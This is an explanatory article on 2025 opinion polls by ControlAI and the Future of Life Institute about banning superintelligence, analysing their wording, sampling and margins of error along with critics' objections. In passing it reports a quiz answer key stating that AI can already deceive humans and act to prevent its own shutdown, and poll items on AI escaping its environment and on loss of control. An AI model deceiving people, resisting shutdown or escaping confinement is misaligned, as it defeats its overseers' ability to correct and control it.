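# Polls on banning superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, and the dispute over their wording

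## Who commissioned the polls, and what were they used for?

In 2025 two campaign groups commissioned opinion polls on whether anyone should build AI smarter than humans, ControlAI in the United Kingdom in January and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States in the autumn. Majorities in both countries opposed building such AI, at least until someone has shown that it is safe. ControlAI used its result to press the British government for a law. FLI released its result alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter demanding a ban. Critics have since questioned how informative the answers are, partly because of the wording and partly because the questions concern a technology that does not yet exist.

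The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the companies pursuing it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of the FLI poll, lists supporters' hopes for it, including solving the major scientific problems, ending scarcity and disease, and keeping up with rival countries. Opponents fear that nobody could control such a system and that it could lead to human extinction.

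### The two groups

FLI was founded in 2014. It lobbies, runs public campaigns and gives grants to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In *Our mission*, FLI writes that companies are developing the most advanced AI in an unsafe and unaccountable way. Before the Statement, FLI published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

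ControlAI is smaller and has a narrower aim. It is a non-profit in both Britain and the US, and its *About Us* page lists drafting bills, winning media coverage and influencing policymakers among its activities. On a page about its British work, ControlAI calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. It says it has briefed more than 150 members of the UK's parliaments since November 2024, as well as the Prime Minister's office.

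Both groups had made up their minds before they asked the public, so each had a preferred answer, which is a reason to look hard at the questions. That doesn't make the results wrong. Professional pollsters did the fieldwork, YouGov for ControlAI and the firm Bryson Gillette for FLI, and campaigners often commission polls.

### What a sample of 2,000 can and cannot tell you

A poll estimates what millions of people think from the answers of one or two thousand. The sample has to be representative, meaning that it resembles the whole population in ways relevant to the answers. No sample is perfectly representative, so pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers. If people over 55 make up 40% of adults but only 20% of respondents, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and each younger person's answer as three quarters of one.

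Weighting corrects only the imbalances that a pollster can measure. If people who answer surveys are more nervous about technology than others of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those traits won't remove the difference, so it matters how respondents are recruited. The best method is to pick people at random from a nearly complete list of the population, as some online panels do. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), at Elon University, used one of these "probability-based" panels to survey 1,005 US adults about AI. Opt-in online panels, which are faster and cheaper, consist of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters surveyed 1,007 likely voters from such panels in two days, weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and past vote, and gave less weight to respondents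 who failed attention checks.

YouGov also polls a panel of people who have signed up. It surveyed 2,344 UK adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the results to represent all UK adults, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them through text messages and a panel. The firm says it selected all of them at random but doesn't say from what list, so the respondents from the panel may still all be people who volunteered to join it.

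The margin of error puts a number on the luck of the draw. If a pollster could repeat a poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share *p* of a sample of *n* people the formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and pollsters usually quote the margin for that worst case. With 2,000 people:

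1.96 × √(0.25/2000) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

Bryson Gillette give exactly this figure. For YouGov's 2,344 people the same sum comes to about 2.0 points.

Both numbers are probably too small. The formula assumes a simple random sample, and weighting makes a sample less precise because a few people's answers count for a lot. Statisticians express this loss as a "design effect", the factor by which the variance grows. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reported a design effect of 1.37 in a survey of 500 users of AI chatbots. The simple formula gives 4.4 points for 500 people, and multiplying by √1.37 raises that to 5.1, the margin the center published. The AI Policy Institute published 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, where the simple formula gives 3.1. Bryson Gillette weighted their sample too, but their 2.2 points doesn't account for it. If their weighting reduced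 precision as much as the AI Policy Institute's did, the true margin would be nearer 3.

A margin of error of three points either way would not overturn the majorities that the campaigners quote. But the margin covers only chance in who gets picked, not the effects of wording or differences between volunteers and everyone else. A poll of 2,000 people can therefore give a precise result that is still skewed by a leading question.

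### ControlAI's poll and the missing AI bill

ControlAI gave its results to TIME as an exclusive. Perrigo (2025) published them in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* on 6 February 2025, the week before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris to discuss AI. The most widely repeated finding was that 60% of Britons favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) had reported that 60% of respondents to an earlier YouGov survey also thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging.

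The poll's political target was a bill setting new AI rules, which the Labour Party had promised before the 2024 election but repeatedly put off introducing once in government. In January 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, was instead talking about AI as a source of economic growth. Perrigo presented the poll as evidence of a widening gap between public opinion and what governments were doing.

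Sixteen British lawmakers from both main parties signed a statement that ControlAI released with the poll. Its text, given in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". The signatories asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but did not explicitly ask for a ban. The poll's finding that 60% would outlaw the technology was therefore used to support a milder request.

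Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, interpreted the result as a demand that Labour keep its word. "The British public is very clear about what they want," he told Perrigo. He argued that a law need not hurt growth, since it could be "surgical", applying only to the most powerful models and leaving most of the industry alone. He also said that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". ControlAI called the findings a "public mandate" on its results page.

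A year later, Andrea Miotti (2026) described the public rather differently in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, writing that most of the public and most decision-makers were still unaware of the risks of superintelligence, and that raising awareness had to come before any serious action. Both descriptions can be true, since people may dislike the idea of smarter-than-human AI without having heard the argument about extinction. But it is hard to treat the 60% as a considered judgment of that argument if most of those respondents had never heard it.

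BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* expressed sympathy for the poll respondents who wanted a ban, but doubted that any law would stop a superintelligence, once built, from trying to escape.

### FLI's poll and the Statement on Superintelligence

FLI published its results on 19 October 2025 and launched the Statement on 22 October. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is the press release for that launch, although FLI's website now dates it March 2026.

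The Statement is one sentence long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. Most scientists would have to agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there would have to be "strong public buy-in".

FLI had gathered an unusual mix of signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Associated Press report, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), opened with the couple.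 FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures. By June 2026, FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015.

Russell said on signing the Statement that it was not a ban in the usual sense, merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the condition about scientific consensus well enough, but it leaves out the condition about public buy-in. Under the Statement, the prohibition would stay in place as long as the public did not want superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe.

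FLI's test for lifting the ban includes both scientific agreement on safety and public buy-in. A survey of the public can measure only the second, and short of a referendum it is not obvious what else could. FLI could therefore announce the test and, on the same day, offer evidence that superintelligence did not meet it. Hardin writes in the opening paragraph of the release that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. Bryson Gillette's report uses similar terms, sorting respondents into "bought in", "ambiguous" and "not bought in". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that no developer had asked humanity whether this was OK. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said, referring to FLI's survey of 2,000 Americans.

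The Statement does not define "strong" buy-in or specify which country's public counts and what question they should be asked. This gives whoever writes the question a lot of power. Meeting the Statement's other condition, a scientific consensus on safety, would presumably also increase public support, because some of the people who opposed superhuman AI (the poll's term for roughly the same thing as superintelligence) in the FLI poll would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

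The headline figure was 64%, the share of respondents in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) who thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Some accounts of the figure left out part of this. Hardin's release mentions only development after scientific agreement on safety, and Nolan repeated that version in Fortune on launch day. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, described the result as 64% agreement with the Statement, although respondents had been asked when to develop the technology, not whether public consent should be a condition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the two answers separately. Its writers also disclosed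 that FLI gives money to their publisher.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, preferred a higher figure, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have reached it by subtracting from 100 the 5% who favoured fast, unregulated development, a figure that Futurism's *Steves Unite* also highlighted. But the remaining 95% includes people who were unsure and people content to let companies develop the technology through normal business processes. Some of the 95% can fairly be described as not wanting a race, but it is a stretch to describe the whole group that way.

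FLI concluded that Americans' support for strict outside supervision of AI gave politicians and the companies a "clear mandate" to proceed cautiously and give trusted scientific institutions a role. In the same document, it encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys of this kind. Three days later, FLI asked people to sign a call for a prohibition, a considerably stronger measure.

By September 2026, both campaigns could cite bills. In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted, though such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Unlike the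 Statement, their proposal had no provision for lifting the ban once scientists and the public agree.

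## What exactly were people asked, and what did they answer?

### ControlAI's ten proposals

YouGov asked British adults whether they supported various proposals for regulating AI. ControlAI published the percentage who supported each of ten of the proposals, and all ten had majority support. Neither ControlAI's results page nor Perrigo's article in TIME gives the exact wording of the questions, so the descriptions in this table are paraphrases. Neither source separates people who opposed a proposal from people who didn't know.

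| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Make developers prove that their systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Make the AI Safety Institute's tests of advanced models mandatory | 82% |
| Hold companies legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitor large clusters of computers | 76% |
| Prohibit AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Give the AI Safety Institute the legal powers of a regulator | 74% |
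| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Introduce a licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The AI Safety Institute is a UK government body that tests companies' models before release. As Perrigo explained, it had no authority at the time of the poll to make a company change or withhold a model. An AI's "environment" is the computer system its developers confine it to.

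The proposal that made the headlines, outlawing smarter-than-human AI, was the least popular of the ten, with 60% support. More people would prohibit AI that can escape its environment than would introduce licences, so the idea of a prohibition did not itself put them off. They were less sure about prohibiting AI merely for being very capable. A law on proving safety had 87% support, which means at least 27% of the sample supported that law but not the ban on smarter-than-human AI. Many people were therefore distinguishing between the proposals, although the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes may have raised all ten figures.

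The most and least popular proposals also differ in what they would stop. A law requiring proof of safety before release would still let a company build a superintelligent system in its own laboratory, which a ban on development would prohibit. If nobody can prove that such a system is safe, both laws would keep it off the market.

Speed seems to matter to some respondents, since 73% wanted to halt the "quick" development of superintelligence but only 60% wanted to prohibit smarter-than-human AI altogether. Similarly, in ControlAI's YouGov poll of October 2023, 74% wanted public policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, while 60% wanted it to prevent superintelligent AI. Opinion barely changed in the 15 months between the two surveys, even though AI improved a great deal.

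The 2023 results also give some idea of how many people may have been undecided in 2025. When YouGov asked whether companies should have to register large training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models), 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. On regulating the creation of AI models, and not just their release, 71% agreed, 9% disagreed and 20% didn't know. On slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, 57% were in favour and 24% against. If about a fifth of respondents were also undecided about the ban in 2025, roughly 20% opposed it, and supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one. This is a guess based on different questions, though, and the true split could be much closer.

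ControlAI also reports that respondents preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach. If YouGov used those words in the question, that matters, because few people would reject a framework described that way. Perrigo reports that only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. The poll appears to be the only one ControlAI commissioned in 2025.

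### What FLI's respondents read

The FLI poll was much longer. It covered respondents' own use of AI, a quiz on what AI can already do, the benefits and risks of two kinds of future AI, and what should be done about them. Bryson Gillette's report presents the topics in this order, and the interviews probably followed it, but the report confirms only that respondents read a description of expert-level AI before rating its benefits and risks.

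While 46% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, 44% had used them minimally or not at all. Respondents therefore needed a description of superhuman AI, which may have been the first thing some of them had ever read about it.

The questionnaire introduced expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Its examples included carrying out a scientific project from start to finish, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist, running a company's strategy, drafting contracts and teaching university courses. Superhuman AI, according to the next description, significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Here the examples were:

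- scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers
- new technologies in fields from biology to computing
- planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations", in business or in a military campaign
- improving its own capabilities and designing better AI
- solving mathematical and philosophical problems that have defeated people for centuries
- coordinating complex systems, such as global shipping, better than institutions run by humans.

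Respondents then read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI very quickly, "potentially within months or even weeks", because expert-level systems could speed up their own improvement. Finally, they read that the technology is controversial, with proponents promising "enormous benefits" and critics warning of "extreme risks". The equivalent sentence about expert-level AI was milder, with "many" benefits and "significant" risks.

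The line about months or weeks is the most alarming part of the text, but most respondents don't seem to have believed it. Bryson Gillette found that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. They may still have come away thinking the matter was urgent.

### Good reasons to build it and good reasons not to

Respondents then saw lists of benefits and risks, and rated each benefit as a good or bad reason to develop the technology and each risk as a good or bad reason not to. Majorities rated every item on both lists a good reason. For superhuman AI, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% said the same of creating abundance and eliminating scarcity. Expanding human capabilities and consciousness was the lowest-rated benefit, at 53%. Among the risks, 66% called human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said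 the same of nobody being able to control the AI. The lowest-rated risk was the transformation of human society and values, at 61%.

Bryson Gillette concludes that people were less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI than about those of expert-level AI. But the two lists of benefits differ. The expert-level list included curing diseases, which scored 83%, while the superhuman list included "ending disease, aging, and death", which scored 58%. The second aim is more ambitious, and some people may not want an end to death at all. Competing with other countries is the only benefit worded the same way on both lists, and its score hardly changed, from 60% for expert-level AI to 59% for superhuman AI.

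The answers on risk are odd. Between 22% and 24% of respondents called each of the six risks of superhuman AI a bad reason not to build the technology, including human extinction, at 23%. Some of those people presumably found extinction far-fetched. Others may have misread the scale and chosen "very bad" because extinction is very bad, when the way to express that worry was to call it a "very good reason" not to build the technology. Such mistakes would make the public look less worried than it is, which would work against FLI's case.

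According to the Future of Life Institute, two-thirds of respondents thought that if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards, the chance of it causing "significant harm to humanity" would be 61% or more. About half expected companies to develop it quickly and with minimal safeguards.

### The 64% and the 5%

The headline figure comes from a question about how the development of expert-level AI and superhuman AI should proceed. Respondents chose one position for each, and Bryson Gillette then sorted them into the three groups in bold.

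| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop | 17% | 30% |
| Develop only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| **Not bought in (the two rows above)** | **57%** | **64%** |
| **Ambiguous** | **22%** | **16%** |
| **Bought in** | **17%** | **16%** |

The figures for expert-level AI come from the Future of Life Institute and Bryson Gillette, and the breakdown of the 64% comes from Transformer. The groups in each column add up to 96%, and the other 4% were presumably not sure. Bryson Gillette's summary gives the "bought in" share for expert-level AI as just under one in ten, but their own tables show 17%.

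Fewer than half of the 64% wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI. The rest, 34% of all respondents, would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were willing to see it built now, so half of all respondents would accept it either immediately or after such a confirmation. Some of those asking for confirmation may doubt that it will ever come, which would put their position close to "never", but the published results don't show how many think so.

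It's also unclear who would do the confirming. The Future of Life Institute describes the 64% as wanting to wait for "scientific agreement", which is close to the Statement's wording. Bryson Gillette and Transformer both give the option without mentioning scientists, so a respondent could have chosen it with a government regulator or even the company's own engineers in mind.

Asking about superhuman AI instead of expert-level AI mostly made existing opposition firmer. The share answering "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI, while the share giving the conditional answer was 6 points lower. The share not "bought in" was only 7 points higher, and the "bought in" share was almost the same in both cases.

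That group combines the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible" with the roughly 11% who chose to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. The Future of Life Institute calls the 5% supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", on the grounds that the leading companies openly say they are racing. But the other answer also describes the status quo, arguably better, since companies were already developing AI as a commercial product under ordinary business law. If both groups count, support for the status quo was 16%, which is still small but about three times the figure the institute publicised.

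Older people and women were more likely to be among the 64%. Of those who supported superhuman AI, 66% were men, 39% were under 35 and 22% worked in technology. Party made less difference. Bryson Gillette describes the people who did not support it as ideologically similar to adults overall. In a September 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, the firm found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

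In the FLI poll, 67% thought superhuman AI would go ahead, and 23% thought the government or the limits of technology would prevent it. Since 64% objected to superhuman AI under current conditions, at least 31% of the sample must have objected to it but expected it anyway.

### Support for several policies at once

In another part of the survey, respondents rated policy approaches one by one, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Here 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and about as many supported regulating it like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe drew 64% support. According to the Future of Life Institute, 12% opposed strong regulation.

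The 64% who supported a pause and the 64% who did not support superhuman AI are separate results. The pause question was about advanced AI in general, and respondents could support other policies as well. Since 73% supported slow development and 64% supported a pause, at least 37% of the sample supported both. Those views are compatible if the slow development comes after the pause. But because of this overlap, the 73% doesn't measure how many people prefer regulation to a ban.

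Some combinations are harder to explain. Bryson Gillette list the groups most likely to support unrestricted development:

| Group | Support for unrestricted development |
|---|---|
| People who work in AI or machine learning | 52% |
| People who say they have advanced or expert knowledge of AI | 46% |
| Technology workers | 39% |
| Daily users of AI | 39% |
| People with low scores on the AI quiz | 39% |

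Support for unrestricted development in the whole sample must therefore have been lower than 39%. Among the AI workers, 52% supported it, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach and had at least as much support, so some of these workers must have supported both. Low scorers on the quiz also liked heavy regulation best, followed by an immediate pause, yet 39% of them supported having no restrictions.

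When low scorers had to choose a single position on superhuman AI, only 23% landed in the "bought in" group, so at least 16% of low scorers said they supported unrestricted development in one part of the survey but did not choose a "bought in" answer in the other. The single-choice question is the better guide to what people prefer, because choosing one policy meant giving up the rest. The difference between the two sets of answers also means the 5% should not be read as the share of Americans who would say yes to unrestricted AI if a pollster proposed it on its own.

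Respondents also said who should decide whether and how to develop the technology. International scientific organisations ranked first, very narrowly ahead of national government agencies, and the companies developing AI ranked fourth. Among respondents who scored low on the quiz, the companies ranked first.

### The knowledge score

The quiz listed abilities, such as recommending films or translating correctly, and respondents said whether AI already had each one, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. Bryson Gillette counted the correct answers and classed 24% of the sample as high scorers (12 to 16 correct), 61% as moderate (8 to 11) and 15% as low (0 to 7).

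High scorers were the most cautious. On superhuman AI, 72% of them were not bought in, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. For expert-level AI, the figures were 71%, 58% and 45%. The low group had only about 300 people, so the simple formula gives a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the 23-point gap between high and low scorers on superhuman AI is far too large to be chance. Bryson Gillette concludes that the more people know about what AI can do, the more likely they are to recognise its risks and support stronger regulation.

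This result is useful to campaigners because it counters the suspicion that people fear AI only because they don't understand it. But respondents' scores may reflect concern about AI as well as knowledge of it, a possibility Bryson Gillette doesn't discuss. Its answer key marks as correct the statements that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents gave the right answer on deception, and fewer still on shutdown. Both answers may well be accurate, but people worried about AI are also the most likely to have heard about these abilities, or to assume AI has them. Those two points would move someone with ten correct answers on the other items from a moderate score to a high one.

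Two items out of 16 probably can't produce the whole gap, but other factors may contribute. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or older, while 36% of the low scorers were under 35, and older people were more opposed to superhuman AI in general. Low scorers were also less likely to agree with reasons for or against developing AI. 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers, and 48% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79%. People who clicked through without much thought would produce the same pattern of low quiz scores and weak opinions.

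Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge show the opposite pattern. Of those not bought in on superhuman AI, 55% said they had no knowledge or only basic knowledge of AI, and 27% had never used an AI tool. Of those bought in, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI every day. Whether knowledge makes Americans more cautious about AI therefore depends on how one measures knowledge. The quiz is more objective, since people overrate themselves and enthusiasts may do so more than most. Rescoring it without the items on deception and shutdown, then comparing people of the same age, would show how much of the gap remains.

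## What do critics say is wrong with the questions, and what is the reply?

Few critics have challenged either poll by name. Chris Smith responded to the ControlAI poll in BGR on the day TIME reported it, but objected to the policy rather than the polling. Smith agreed with the 87% who wanted proof of safety and the 75% who wanted to prohibit AI that can escape, but called a ban on smarter-than-human AI futile because other countries would build it anyway. Even if Smith is right, YouGov may have measured support for the ban accurately.

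Critics have said much more about the Statement and other AI polls than about these two polls, but several of their objections would apply here too. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, says in its guide *What does the public think about AI* that the results of AI surveys depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

### A technology nobody has seen

Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, reported that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". *Polling as Propaganda*, an article by the US technology think tank ITIF, dismisses the question as a "science-fiction hypothetical". ITIF prefers another result from the same survey, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic.

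Unlike with petrol prices, people have no experience of superhuman AI to draw on, so some will make up an answer on the spot, which survey researchers call a pseudo-opinion. Respondents may also picture quite different things when asked about it.

This happens even with AI that already exists. *What Do People Really Think About AI*, published by Second Raven in October 2025, asked 500 US adults a question from an Ipsos poll, whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had tools like ChatGPT in mind, but others thought of fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. Among those who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered its effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The interviews came after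 the answers, so some people may have been justifying a view they already held, but the overall figure still combined two groups with very different opinions.

The objection is more damaging to the ControlAI poll, because ControlAI's published results don't define "smarter-than-human". The term could cover a chess program, which already plays better than any human. FLI's respondents read a definition of superhuman AI and six examples, so they were at least judging the same description.

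Respondents may have pictured different things, since even specialists do. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with FLI's Max Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball imagined a system that beats every human at coding and legal reasoning and has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics. He saw no reason not to call it superintelligent, but he didn't find it inherently dangerous. Tegmark was thinking of machines that do everything better than people, including AI research and building robot factories, and so no longer need us. FLI's description of superhuman AI could fit either.

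Others reply to the charge of science fiction by pointing out that companies are trying to build superintelligence. Bryson Gillette told respondents this, and Perrigo made the same point about the British poll, adding that several technology chiefs expected such systems within years. Many members of the public apparently agreed about the timing, as the Future of Life Institute reported that 49% of its respondents expected superhuman AI within five years.

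Tegmark argues that once a superintelligence had taken control, it would be too late to regulate it. If he is right, a poll question about a ban is useful only while it is hypothetical, even though people could give better-informed answers once the technology exists.

The polls also leave open how firmly people hold their answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, compares them with polls on abortion taken before the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which showed that ending it would be unpopular but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. Jain's own survey of 3,008 registered voters, in May and June 2026, found opposition to banning automation in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

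Those examples suggest that opposition to AI could harden once people feel its effects, but it could also soften when they learn what a policy involves. Jain's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that voters who support a universal basic income haven't settled whether they mean $15,000 a year or $50,000. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have had even less reason to work out the details.

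### Safe by whose standard?

Hardly anyone wants an unsafe superintelligence, so it is easy to choose the answer that companies should develop superintelligence only after someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable. Respondents can choose that answer whether they expect the confirmation within a few years or never.

This probably explains some, but not all, of the opposition in the two polls. In the FLI poll, 30% of respondents chose "never" over the conditional answer. In Britain, 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, a proposal that ControlAI describes without any safety condition.

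Ball criticized the equivalent clause in the Statement for nearly the opposite reason, because he thought it demanded too much. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, he said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". "Until proven safe" worried him because he didn't understand how existing research could continue under such a rule.

Ball explained why in the debate with Tegmark, saying that researchers have to build at least big parts of a superintelligence and test them in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, he said, only some specially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly. Ball also said that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The US aviation authority, for example, checks that a plane's turbines and many other parts meet particular standards, rather than making the manufacturer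 prove that the plane won't crash.

Defenders of the Statement replied that a principle can come before its implementation. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a vague declaration is useful because it shows people that others share their concern, and they can draw up specific plans afterwards. Tegmark said that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was surprised that Ball objected to the condition, because he had assumed that FLI included it as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

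Tegmark told Shapira's audience that the vagueness was deliberate, but he also gave some specifics. He wants an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. Companies would have to persuade independent experts, with numbers, that the harms were acceptably small. His model was the rule for nuclear reactors, which he said requires a company to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime, not a ban.

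He had a point, and it matters for the polls because the British public distinguished between licensing and prohibition. In the ControlAI poll, 71% supported licensing, compared with 60% for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Tegmark's account of what the Statement would mean in practice is closer to licensing, the more popular proposal.

A numerical standard still wouldn't settle the question, because experts disagree so much about the risk. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing many people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could legally launch a superintelligence without approval. If Ball is right, superintelligence might already meet a fairly strict safety standard. Both men could agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and still disagree about whether to start building it tomorrow. thezvi,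 who signed the Statement, doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop the technology, but reported no question about what standard the deciders should apply. The 64% is therefore decent evidence that Americans accept the principle of safety before development. It gives a legislator very little evidence of support for a particular test, regulator or penalty.

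Safety may not be the main worry for some respondents. Ball suspected that many signatories of the Statement had vaguer concerns than Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed that their reasons varied widely. Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon objected to American workers depending on handouts, and religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. The public's reasons seem just as mixed. In the FLI poll, 65% called the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same of extinction. Proof that the AI could be controlled wouldn't reassure people who object to that concentration of power.

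### What would a ban cost?

A ban might have drawbacks. Smith expected governments to fund covert projects even if they had all agreed to a ban, and doubted that AI would deliver its breakthroughs in medicine and science without superintelligence. Ball thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing itself down while others did not. He also worried about the long-term effects of approval regimes. He argued that the medicines regulator built its trials around average results in large populations, and that this system now obstructs treatments tailored to one patient. His worst fear was tyranny, which he thought licensing could make more likely by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

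As ControlAI describes them, none of the ten proposals in its poll mentions a downside. The FLI poll did better because its respondents rated six benefits of superhuman AI, including competing with other countries, which gave them some chance to consider what the world might give up. But they rated these benefits as reasons to build the technology, not as losses from a ban. Bryson Gillette reported no question on whether people would still want to hold back if another country went ahead, or on what enforcement they would accept.

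A question that mentions the downsides of a ban would be hard to write fairly, because the two sides also disagree about what those downsides are. Tegmark believes that China's leaders would never let a company build something that might overthrow them, so he rejects the claim that China will build superintelligence first if America holds back. A pollster who added "even if China builds it first" would be asking respondents to assume that Tegmark is wrong.

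Sceptics of earlier polls on pausing AI have cited a 2017 survey on animal farming as a warning. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, reported that 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Those figures left out people with no opinion; with them included, support was 42% and 43% respectively. Yet only around 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, and in the same survey 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice.

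Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports two attempts in 2022 to test how solid such support was. The think tank's researchers asked about the slaughterhouse ban, not the one on factory farming. They explained what a slaughterhouse is and gave a short argument from each side. Respondents read that opponents say people have a right to eat meat and that current practices provide it at an affordable price.

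| Survey | Support for banning slaughterhouses |
|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2017, counting people with no opinion | 43% |
| Rethink Priorities, first survey, arguments from both sides | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, first survey, arguments plus a request to explain the answer | 8% |
| Rethink Priorities, second survey, arguments plus a request to explain the answer | 16% |

The first survey had only 350 people in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20% runs from 11% to 35%, still well below 43%. The second survey, with 2,698 people, is more reliable, and 68% of its respondents opposed the ban. If British support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI shrank in the same proportion as the fall from 43% to 16%, it would drop from 60% to about 22%.

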